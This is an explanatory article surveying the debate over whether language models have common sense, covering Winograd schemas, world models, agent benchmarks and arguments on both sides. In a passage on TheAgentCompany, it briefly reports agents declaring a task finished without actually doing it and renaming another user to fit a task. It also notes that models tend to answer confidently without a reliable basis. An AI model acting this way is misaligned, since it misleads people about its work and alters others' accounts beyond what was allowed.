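# Whether language models have common sense, and how a lack of it makes chatbots exploitable

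## What common sense means and how machines are tested for it

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people expect of most adults, together with the ability to apply it without a reminder. Artificial intelligence researchers have wanted to give it to machines since the 1950s. The dispute today is about language models, the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models pass professional exams, but when people asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, some models advised walking. The answer is obvious to a person because the car has to be there to be washed. People leave this out of the question because they expect the listener to infer it.

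### A definition from 1958

The computer scientist John McCarthy gave an early definition of common sense in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958). He proposed a program, the Advice Taker, that a person could improve by telling it things instead of rewriting its code. By his definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what someone tells it and what it already knows. He did not specify how wide that class must be.

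McCarthy's worked example is a man sitting at his desk at home, where his car is too, who wants to get to the airport. *Getting to the Airport*, by Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, calls this the oldest planning problem in AI. Even a child would know that the man should walk to the car and drive. For a machine to reach the same answer, McCarthy needed sixteen premises in logical notation. Some state that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are both in the county. Others are rules. One rule is that a person who is at a car can drive it from one place to another if the car is at the first place and both places are in an area where driving is possible. From these premises, the program was to work out that the man can walk to the car, that he will then be at the car and can drive it to the airport, and that these two steps achieve his goal. It would then issue the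 first instruction, which is to walk from the desk to the car. Nobody states the driving rule in ordinary life, and the car wash question depends on a similar rule.

McCarthy thought that storing such premises was the easier part of the job. The intelligence of the Advice Taker, "if any", would lie in the procedures that chose which premises to reason from, because reasoning from everything the program knew at once would take too long. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine that held countless millions of facts would pick out the few that matter. He doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe by their relevance to a given problem, and he called the paper half-baked. He also listed what the sixteen premises left out, such as the time of the flight and the chance that a taxi would be cheaper. McCarthy answered that he had meant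 the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning. He argued that the conceptual difficulties were all present at this small scale, and that adding complexity would be easy once someone solved them. He left the details of selection to a later paper, and he had not yet begun to program the system.

The exchange illustrates the difference between knowing a fact and using it without being asked, both of which the term "common sense" covers. A system could answer correctly that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, and still recommend walking there. A test that asks for facts directly would miss this failure.

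### Three senses of the term

The social psychologist Martin Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguishes eight meanings of "common sense" and recommends asking which one a speaker has in mind when they claim that a machine has it. Three of them are needed to understand the dispute over language models.

The most familiar meaning of common sense is a stock of everyday knowledge to reason from. This knowledge seems self-evident, nearly everyone shares it, and an ordinary upbringing is enough to acquire it. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that people have to take such principles for granted in daily life, without being able to give reasons for them. Until recently, Chinese schools taught a subject of this kind called *changshi*, meaning what every young Chinese person should know. Bauer places most AI research in this category, and McCarthy's premises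 about desks and cars are a small stock of such knowledge.

Common sense can also mean practical judgement, which Bauer, following the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, places between intuition and formal rules. Formal methods fall short when no model exists for the situation, when the data are poor, or when several models fit and no further formula can choose among them. Intuition is always available, but people often struggle to justify it when asked how they know. Civil servants and judges use practical judgement when they weigh a rule against the case in front of them. A chatbot that handles refund requests needs something similar, since its instructions cannot cover every customer's situation.

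Common sense can also mean the shared sense of a community, an idea Bauer traces to the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico. People who live together attend to the same problems and inherit the same conventions, so they can judge many things alike without reflecting on them. This meaning emphasizes belonging and an orientation toward a common good. A machine could know every everyday fact and still lack common sense as Vico meant it, because it doesn't belong to the community. A multiple-choice test can hardly measure this, but much of the philosophical argument about whether machines can be more than tools depends on it.

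### From language model to chatbot

A language model begins as a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, software feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across a vast body of text. Nobody enters facts about cars or suitcases. Anything the model learns about them, it learns because it helps predict sentences written by people who knew about them.

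A model fresh from this stage mostly just continues text. When given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in print. Developers therefore train it further, typically on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of competing answers, until it reliably responds helpfully. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering.

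A chatbot is a product that a company builds around such a model. The company, or operator, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages. It might tell the model to discuss only the operator's own flights and to offer no legal advice. For every reply, software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents or search results into one long text, which the model continues. Markers show who each part came from, but the model receives both the operator's rules and the user's requests as text. The operator may also connect the model to tools, so that it can look up an order or issue a refund, and set permissions that limit what those tools can do. No system prompt covers everything that users will type, so the operator relies on the model to recognize what a sensible employee would in the remaining cases.

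### Cyc and the Winograd schema

Before language models, the direct way to give a machine common sense was to write it in by hand. The largest such effort is Cyc. Bauer writes that since 1985 the project has been building up entities, types, concepts and assertions in a formal notation, one domain after another. Cyc addresses the first half of McCarthy's problem, but Bar-Hillel's question still applies, because having many facts in a knowledge base doesn't ensure that a program will find the right one when it needs it.

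A test of common sense therefore has to make a machine use what it knows. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one that seemed to do this, the Winograd Schema Challenge, based on an example by Terry Winograd. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the five people who wrote it, had helped Levesque build the test.

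A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. The best-known one starts with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, because both nouns are singular objects and either could be large or small. A reader has to know that one thing fails to fit inside another when the thing is too big or the container too small, and readers apply this so quickly that most would never notice the ambiguity. Other schemas require knowledge of stacking, lines of sight, or gratitude. One of them, about a man who seems ungrateful after someone paid for his college education, might not work well in a country where college is nearly free, so common-sense knowledge is less universal than the philosophers supposed.

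The designers expected the format to resist statistical methods. A contestant sees only one sentence of each pair, which the organisers pick at random. Any clue that does not depend on the changed word points to the same noun in both versions, so it must be wrong in one of them. A program that always chooses the most recent noun, for example, will be right only half the time. Further rules were meant to exclude clues in the changed word itself. The designers disallowed "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also disallowed a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" appear together so often in text that a program could find the answer by counting. Schemas that meet these rules are usually called Google-proof. *A Google-Proof Collection of French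 Winograd Schemas* (Amsili and Seminck, 2017) describes them as problems that only extensive world knowledge can resolve.

The expectation held for some years. The challenge ran as a contest only once, in July 2016, and Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best score was 58% on 60 problems. These were pronoun questions from published books, used in a qualifying round that no entrant passed. Most entrants had hand-coded the knowledge that the published examples needed, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones. Kocijan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which a logic-based algorithm solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and gathered the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when an automatic parser did the processing. The algorithm could make the deductions, but it was hard to supply it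 with the right material, which is close to what Bar-Hillel had complained of sixty years earlier.

### How models passed, and why that settled little

Language models came at the problem from another side. A common method is to write the sentence out twice, once with "the trophy" and once with "the suitcase" in place of "it", and to take whichever version the model rates as more probable. Some researchers also fine-tuned their models, which means that they trained them further on similar pronoun problems. Kocijan and colleagues collect the results on the standard set of 273 sentences:

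| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language model, no fine-tuning | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 40,000 similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in a study that used 143 of the schemas, and 86.5% in another study whose method nobody described. So by the end of 2019, the best model scored about as well as people did.

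One explanation is that some of the schemas were bad. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker must get "it" repaired, and "roof" is more closely associated with repairs than "tree" is. These sentences account for only a little of the success, since a system that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also blamed lenient scoring, leftover patterns in the data and leakage from the models' huge training sets. When they corrected for these, scores fell significantly. But they studied models with special training for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues grant that the criticism does not apply to models without it. GPT-3 had no such training, so its score of 88.3% is harder to explain away.

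A deeper problem was the designers' assumption that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, because people do. Kocijan and colleagues now call this a mistake. A model with a hundred billion parameters and half a trillion words of training text can learn enough linguistic patterns to resolve the trophy sentence, and what it has learned may be useful only for pronouns. A person uses the same fact about containers to read that sentence, to pack a box, and to see that an article is too long for its page. A Winograd score does not show whether a model's knowledge carries over in this way. Some evidence suggested that it did not. When researchers offered models correct and incorrect explanations for their own right answers, the models often could not pick the correct one.

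The critics did partly change their standard once machines succeeded, since the designers acknowledge having believed that success would mean a good deal. Others had warned them from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language-processing researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the challenge to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because both had weaknesses that a system could exploit without the intelligence the tests were supposed to detect.

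Because the test was weak, GPT-3's pass left open whether it had common sense. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of consistent commonsense reasoning in language models, but their verdict covers only systems up to the first ChatGPT. They thought a better test would have a machine read a long document and answer free-form questions about it, or have a person probe its understanding in conversation. Both are slow to run and hard to score. Davis's own list of commonsense benchmarks, the fixed question sets that researchers use to compare models, had by then reached 157, and almost none of them allowed free-form answers.

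## The case that language models lack common sense

Ernest Davis helped build the Winograd challenge, but when machines beat it, he was not persuaded that they had acquired common sense. He often writes with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Marcus and Davis (2025) argue in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that much of what they described as missing in 2015 is still missing.

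When Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 in 2020, they found that it often got basic facts about the physical world wrong. By January 2025, newer models no longer made the same mistakes, but they made others. When Davis asked a preview model from OpenAI spatial and physical questions, its answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth, and confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. Marcus and Davis write that developers can fix any one example, but that "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found".

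The argument is that understanding generalizes. A person who knows that the far side of the moon faces away from the earth can answer many questions about what an astronaut there would see. If training had given a model the same understanding, correcting one mistake should prevent others like it. When similar mistakes keep appearing, the corrections have probably fixed only the cases people complained about.

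A model that was gradually acquiring general understanding could also produce new failures after every fix, because testers would move on to harder questions. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether failures become rarer on new questions of equal difficulty, and a list of examples can't show that. In a follow-up study of math and science problems, quoted in Marcus's newsletter, Davis judged o1-preview "very much stronger" than GPT-4 with plug-ins had been in August 2023. The recurring failures are therefore better evidence that models' common sense is unreliable than that they have none. Marcus and Davis mostly argue that it is unreliable, and they allow that language models may have some form of knowledge.

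### Keeping track of things

Marcus and Davis think current systems lack a way to reason about entities that interact in space and persist in time. Someone who hears that the keys are in a bag and the bag is now in the kitchen knows where the keys are without knowing the size of the keys or the bag. Marcus and Davis once designed a formal model of such reasoning about containers. It needed knowledge of objects, time, geometry, actions and the history of each object, along with the logic to combine them.

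Marcus calls such a record of things and their properties a world model, which *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defines as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. An ant has one, since it tracks its position as it wanders and can then go straight home. A video game has one too, and its programmers know where the program stores each character's location. But nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds all its information about a particular person. Marcus thinks the model instead reconstructs facts from fragments of text each time, so small changes in context can change the answer.

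Marcus's main example is chess. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, and a model can get through the opening by repeating common sequences. By the middle of the game there are billions of positions, and models begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3, which has a reasoning mode, to play illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus takes this as a bad sign for everyday situations, which have no written rules.

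The chess games show that these models did not keep a reliable record of the board, but the models may still have had some internal record, spread across many parameters where no one can easily read it. Marcus accepts that one study of a system that played Othello made a solid case for an internal model of the board, but he knows of no equivalent for more complicated games.

The remedy also has problems. According to Quanta Magazine, SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a handmade model of toy blocks to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Such models did not work in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Marcus and Davis do not claim to have a finished alternative, and they call their own container model "hardly elegant". They also doubt that a physics simulator like those in video games would be enough.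 A simulator helps only when the task is prediction, a precise answer is useful, and the physics and measurements are accurate, but nobody has accurate measurements for the keys in the bag.

Other researchers share the diagnosis and want machines to learn world models. Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) names Google, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, and notes that their approaches differ. Marcus says he is unsure whether he and LeCun mean the same thing by "world model".

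### What people fall back on

Hector Levesque, who proposed the Winograd challenge, has a different account of what is missing. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge, gained from experience, to achieve ordinary practical goals. They emphasize "ability" because they think researchers have concentrated on the knowledge and neglected its use.

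In Brachman and Levesque's account, most of what people do is routine, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. When something unusual interrupts the routine, people turn first to common sense, which draws on past experience to explain the event or suggest what to do next. If that fails, they think harder. A system that has only trained expertise lacks these fallbacks, so it fails abruptly in situations its expertise doesn't cover, often in ways that look silly. Researchers call this brittleness. It was a well-known weakness of the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. Brachman and Levesque see the same weakness in systems trained on large amounts of data, including self-driving cars, and they oppose deploying any autonomous system that lacks common sense.

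Adding more facts would not make up for a lack of common sense. Cyc had more than 1,100 specialized reasoning modules by 2019, but Brachman and Levesque regard programs like it as "fact calculators". The user supplies the question and decides what matters, and the program has no goals of its own that the answer could serve. It also lacks an overall design that determines when to use common sense, which piece of knowledge to consider next, and when to give up and try something else. Brachman and Levesque see Bar-Hillel's problem of selecting the relevant facts at the right time as the core of common sense.

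Their paper appeared before ChatGPT, but if their theory is right, more training text will not be enough to make later models robust either. Failures should persist where the routine answer is wrong and nothing signals that the situation is unusual. The car wash question is an example, since it looks like any other question about a short trip. A reasoning mode offers something like the slower kind of thinking, but the system must also detect when that thinking is needed.

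This is hard to test on a chatbot. The limits of an expert system for diagnosing infections were obvious, but a language model's training text touches on nearly every subject. If people decide that a situation was beyond a model's expertise only after the model fails, the theory can explain any failure without being able to predict it. A fair test would have to specify in advance which situations count as unforeseen.

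### Experience of the world

Some sceptics think text is the wrong source of common sense. Latapie (2025), in *Common Sense Is All You Need*, points out that all animals have enough common sense to find food and avoid danger, and none learned it by reading. He argues that it comes from embodiment, meaning acting in an environment and learning from the results, as when someone slips on a wet floor and then walks more slowly.

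Latapie does not require a physical body. He also accepts abstract environments such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. His position therefore counts less against language models than it first appears to, because a model that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages is also acting in an environment and seeing the results.

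He also wants systems to start with very little prior knowledge, as he believes people and animals do. Brachman and Levesque cite the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum for nearly the opposite view, that people begin life with "more content than we thought". If Tenenbaum is right, a system can start with extensive prior knowledge and still have common sense, although the source of that knowledge may matter.

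Latapie predicts that larger models will bring smaller and smaller gains, and that progress will level off short of full autonomy. Self-driving cars, for instance, would still need restricted areas or occasional remote help. His evidence is that scores had stalled on three computer-vision benchmarks, none of which tests a language model. But progress has continued in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt in May 2026. That is evidence against a general plateau, but it doesn't show much about how a machine would handle an unexpected event on the road.

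Two publications from 2026 extend the argument from experience. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ ніколи не зможе мислити як людина* describes the computer scientist Peter Denning's view that common sense is partly tacit, meaning that people cannot put all of it into words. A virtuoso violinist, for example, cannot pass on the feel of playing by describing it. Denning concludes that making language models larger will not give them such knowledge. Shipton's *AI makes mistakes because of its lack of human knowledge, says report* describes how Harry Collins, Simon Thorne and colleagues stress upbringing instead. They argue that school and social life teach people to judge whether evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. This view resembles Vico's idea that people get common sense from belonging to a community. Collins, Thorne and colleagues say models lack this training and have a "response imperative",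 a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. Researchers could measure this tendency by counting how often a model answers when a sensible person would say "I don't know".

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke gives the main reason to doubt that language models lack common sense, writing in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that they have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". A computer can't get its feet wet, but people have written enough about wet feet for a model to imitate an understanding of them. A lack of tacit knowledge limits a chatbot only where the right answer depends on that knowledge and text contains too little trace of it.

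### Which failures recur

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the published research and divides language models' reasoning failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from how developers build and train the models, and they appear across many tasks. Application-specific failures belong to one area, such as social reasoning. Robustness failures occur when a model that does well on a task does worse after someone changes a detail that should make no difference.

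Several of the recurring failures involve common sense. Models often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed, as when a model answers the car wash question as if it were only about distance. They may handle two facts separately but fail to combine them. They make mistakes about the size and weight of objects, whether one object is above or inside another, and what a person can do with an object. They also have trouble working out what other people believe. GPT-3 largely failed standard tests of this ability, and o1-mini can solve many of them, but small changes to the questions still cause errors in newer models. Similarly, when developers reduce biases in judgement in one setting, the biases often return in another.

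These findings support Marcus and Davis, because the same kinds of error recur in new forms. The survey offers two reasons for these errors. Training rewards the most likely continuation of a text, which favors familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. Models that learn from text alone also get no feedback from the physical world, a reason close to Latapie's.

Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, says the survey shows the breadth of a problem that nearly a trillion dollars of spending has not changed. He recalls warning in 2012 that deep learning, the method behind language models, had no way to represent causal relationships. The survey is less one-sided than Marcus, since it also records clear progress between GPT-3 and o1-mini. Much of its evidence comes from models that were already old when it was published. It identifies failures that persisted through several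 generations of models, but it does not show how often the models of late 2026 commit them.

### The charge of cherry-picking

Anyone can make a capable system look foolish by publishing only its mistakes, but this weakens only some of the sceptics' claims. One illegal move proves that a model does not always apply the rules of chess, however many legal moves it has made. A collection of mistakes can't show how often a model fails, or whether people would do better. The blogger Scott Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, and argues in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well.

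Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing test questions according to a rule, before they know which ones a model will get wrong. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) defends this approach and argues that deliberately altered questions reveal more about general competence than benchmark scores do. In the method Song and colleagues describe, a researcher changes something irrelevant throughout a benchmark, such as the order of the answers or the names of the characters, and scores the model again. Any drop in the score is an average over all the questions, including those the model still gets right.

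Selection can still occur earlier. In their survey, Song and colleagues say that research on failures typically begins with a simple test that reveals a glaring failure, and then scales up the test. Tests that models pass at first are less likely to become large studies, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some failures. A reader commenting on *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* complains that people keep citing critical studies long after developers have fixed the fault. Some reports of failure may also be wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines a claim that models are worse than people at understanding very simple statements, and argues that the original work overestimated people and underestimated models.

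Song and colleagues propose keeping a permanent collection of failures, adding new cases to it and testing each new model on all of them. If the curators also recorded how many new questions they tried before finding each failure, the collection would show whether failures are becoming rarer, which is the most important evidence missing from Marcus and Davis's argument.

### Marcus on the models of 2026

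In January 2025, Marcus and Davis predicted that agents, which are models that take actions through software, would not work well without major progress in common sense. They wrote that such progress might require wholesale changes in how people build AI. They cited TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace with 175 office tasks, in which the best model, Claude 3.5, scored 24%. One agent had to write to a file whose name ended in ".docx" and did not infer that it should be a Word document. Another asked a colleague whom to meet next, received a name, and treated the task as finished without contacting that person. A third could not find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match.

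Marcus stands by his diagnosis. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in February 2025, he argued that pure scaling, or relying on larger models and more data, had failed to produce human-level general intelligence. By November 2026 he was saying that companies no longer rely on it. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he believes that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional code and avoided admitting it. He calls the result neurosymbolic because it combines a neural network with explicit rules, a kind of hybrid he had recommended in 2022. Some evidence supports his description. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code around the model in Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code was more than 500,000 lines long, and university researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure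 around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

On this account, better agents would not refute the prediction, since developers changed their methods much as Marcus and Davis said they might have to. But the added code does not supply the representations of objects, space, time and causes that they said were missing. Infobae describes the code as managing permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject, while the model supplies the knowledge. Such code can stop an agent from declaring a task finished before anyone has checked it, which would have helped in TheAgentCompany. If agents built this way come to handle everyday situations reliably, that would support Marcus's case against pure scaling but weaken his and Davis's claim about what common sense requires.

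## The case that language models have common sense

People who think that language models have common sense start with the ordinary requests that models handle well. They argue that a machine without common sense could not get so many of these right. Sceptics mostly cite models' mistakes, and hardly anyone collects the successes because they are unsurprising.

### The argument from breadth

Almost every request leaves out most of what a good answer depends on. McCarthy needed sixteen premises to work out how one man could get to the airport, and Bar-Hillel could still name things they omitted. Language models give useful answers to incomplete requests on nearly any subject, although nobody wrote the premises down for them. It would also have been impossible to prepare an answer to every request, so defenders conclude that models fill the gaps from general knowledge of how the world works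 and what people want.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give an example that shows how much a small request can leave out. A user asks a phone assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods, so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. A good response depends on several things that the user does not mention:

- The podcast is playing through the user's own AirPods, so the assistant has to pair the phone with the colleague's and switch to them.
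- Stereo can send different sound to each ear, and each person will hear only one side. The assistant should therefore play the same sound through both earbuds.
- The phone's balance is far to the right, which would leave one listener straining to hear, so the assistant should centre it.
- Changing the sound setting pauses the podcast. The user expects to be listening at the end, so the assistant should start it again.

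One model did all of this in eight steps. Its steps included checking the sound setting so that each person would hear the full podcast. Other assumptions are so obvious that the test does not check them, such as that both people want the same episode and that the colleague has agreed to lend her earbuds.

A long task requires many more assumptions than a short one, and one wrong assumption can ruin it. Suppose a task depends on fifty assumptions and the model's errors on them are independent. A model that completes half of such tasks must get each assumption right about 98.6% of the time, because 0.986^50 is about 0.5. Either side of the debate over common sense can cite this result, since the model gets nearly every assumption right but fails half the tasks.

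*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements on average, where meeting one meant getting it right at least 98% of the time. For requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the figure was 65.2%, so developers often spell out what a model would have done anyway. But rewording the prompt could change which requirements a model met, and model updates hurt performance on unstated requirements almost twice as much as on stated ones. Some of the misses may not be lapses of common sense, since a developer can want things that no sensible adult would guess.

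Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 scenarios like the one with the earbuds. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario but all of them in only 48.3% of scenarios. These figures don't measure how often models fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be hard. Software revised each draft until a model failed it or the attempts ran out, and the researchers discarded any scenario that every leading model passed. They also discarded any that no leading model passed, so at least one passed each scenario that remained. Both researchers work at Labelbox, a company that sells data for training and testing models.

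### Competence and performance

Defenders explain many of the failures with the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who does well on a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves. They define a machine's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions.

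Psychologists use the distinction to question both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf say that language model researchers use it almost entirely to question successes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which researchers overlook people's slips but expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with the same ability.

Some apparent failures come from how models are tested. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. A model can also fail because it cannot produce an answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in a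 test of whether a model understands that someone else holds a false belief, such a model may still assign a higher probability to the right answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating these probabilities as a model's competence and its replies as its performance, though it acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether the distinction is useful for AI.

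Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run more or fewer rounds of internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the number of rounds had changed, so the first answer did not show that the model lacked the knowledge about containers. A reasoning mode similarly lets ordinary chatbots do more computation before answering.

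This defence needs limits, or it could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf accept an obstacle as an excuse only if it lowers performance and has nothing to do with the ability in question. Too little computing time meets that condition, since people need time to think too. The lack of a hint doesn't meet it, because part of common sense is using what one knows without a reminder.

In the familiar river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever told ChatGPT that the boat could hold everything, it still gave the long solution with several trips. When they also told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat at once. They compare ChatGPT to an inattentive student who answers the question he expected. This is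 a fair excuse if the question is whether ChatGPT can reason about boats, but not if the question is whether it has common sense, because a sensible adult should notice the large boat without the warning.

### Cappelen and Dever on what models lack

Few defenders go as far as Cappelen and Dever (2025), who argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They start by observing that it answers questions, suggests what to do on a weekend in Paris and in what order, and corrects itself when someone points out a mistake. They then argue that having one mental ability implies having others. On their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows things also has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions require intentions and goals.

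Sceptics usually respond that models cannot have some ability because they lack something it requires, such as a body, a concept of truth or a model of the world. Cappelen and Dever call this exchange the Game of Lacks. A defender can reply that the ability does not require the missing thing, and show this by finding people or animals who have the ability without it. A defender can also reply that the model has the thing in an unfamiliar form. If understanding requires perception, for example, perhaps a model perceives the world through text that people wrote about what they saw.

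The most contentious reply, from Cappelen and Dever, reverses the sceptic's argument. If answering questions requires understanding, they say, then ChatGPT's answers are evidence that it understands. For comparison, suppose there is good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that the killer must have owned a gun and Smith did not. If the objector has little evidence about the gun, the sensible conclusion is that Smith owned one. Cappelen and Dever accept that their reply works only when the evidence that ChatGPT can answer questions is stronger than the evidence that it lacks understanding.

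These replies have some force against Latapie's claim that common sense comes from acting in an environment. If models handle everyday matters well, perhaps such experience is unnecessary, or perhaps text supplies enough of it. The replies are weaker against Marcus and Davis, who argue that models lack something common sense requires but also point to questions that models get wrong. Those errors are direct evidence about whether models have common sense.

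Cappelen and Dever answer that kind of evidence by pointing out that people fail too. They call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and ignore questions, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. But common sense is something people expect of adults, so an eight-year-old is the wrong comparison. Someone can have a rich mental life and no common sense, so ChatGPT could have the mind Cappelen and Dever describe and still give foolish advice.

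### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that current language models have general intelligence. The four academics work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence as strong performance across many areas, including practical reasoning, mathematics, language, science and creative work.

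Chen and colleagues think people wrongly impose several requirements for general intelligence. They argue that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect or able to do everything, since no person is. It also need not work like a human brain, surpass one, or have a body that moves. On the last point, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They also argue that models can make false statements and still be intelligent, as people can despite their false memories and biases.

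They propose three levels of evidence instead of one decisive test. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They say leading models have reached the first two levels. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

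Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on common sense. Gold medals cannot support the relevant claim, which is about practical reasoning, because olympiad problems state the conditions that matter and questions about errands usually leave them out. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and that the question itself is a bigger problem than their answer.

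Part of the disagreement comes from how people test the models. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In friendly conversation, an ordinary user implicitly compares the model with other ordinary people, and it passes. It fails when an expert probes for weaknesses, because the expert compares it with an ideally intelligent person with every feature experts look for. A test of common sense should instead compare the model with an ordinary adult facing the same hard questions.

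### The sceptics' answer and the defenders' reply

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied directly to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen. Marcus and his colleagues do not think this showed that pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. They would judge a system by whether it remains reliable in new or uncertain situations and avoids systematic failure.

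They also cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models tended to give confident answers, even when the material included warnings of uncertainty.

Millière and Rathkopf reply to the argument about pigeons that a machine that adds by an unfamiliar method can still add, provided that the method works for new numbers and is not just a table of memorized sums. They call the demand for a human method mechanistic chauvinism. The two sides are closer than they sound, because both care about whether an ability extends to new cases. But this reply does not answer the objection from the news study, where the difference in method led to a difference in behaviour, and knowing when the evidence is too weak to judge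 is an important part of common sense.

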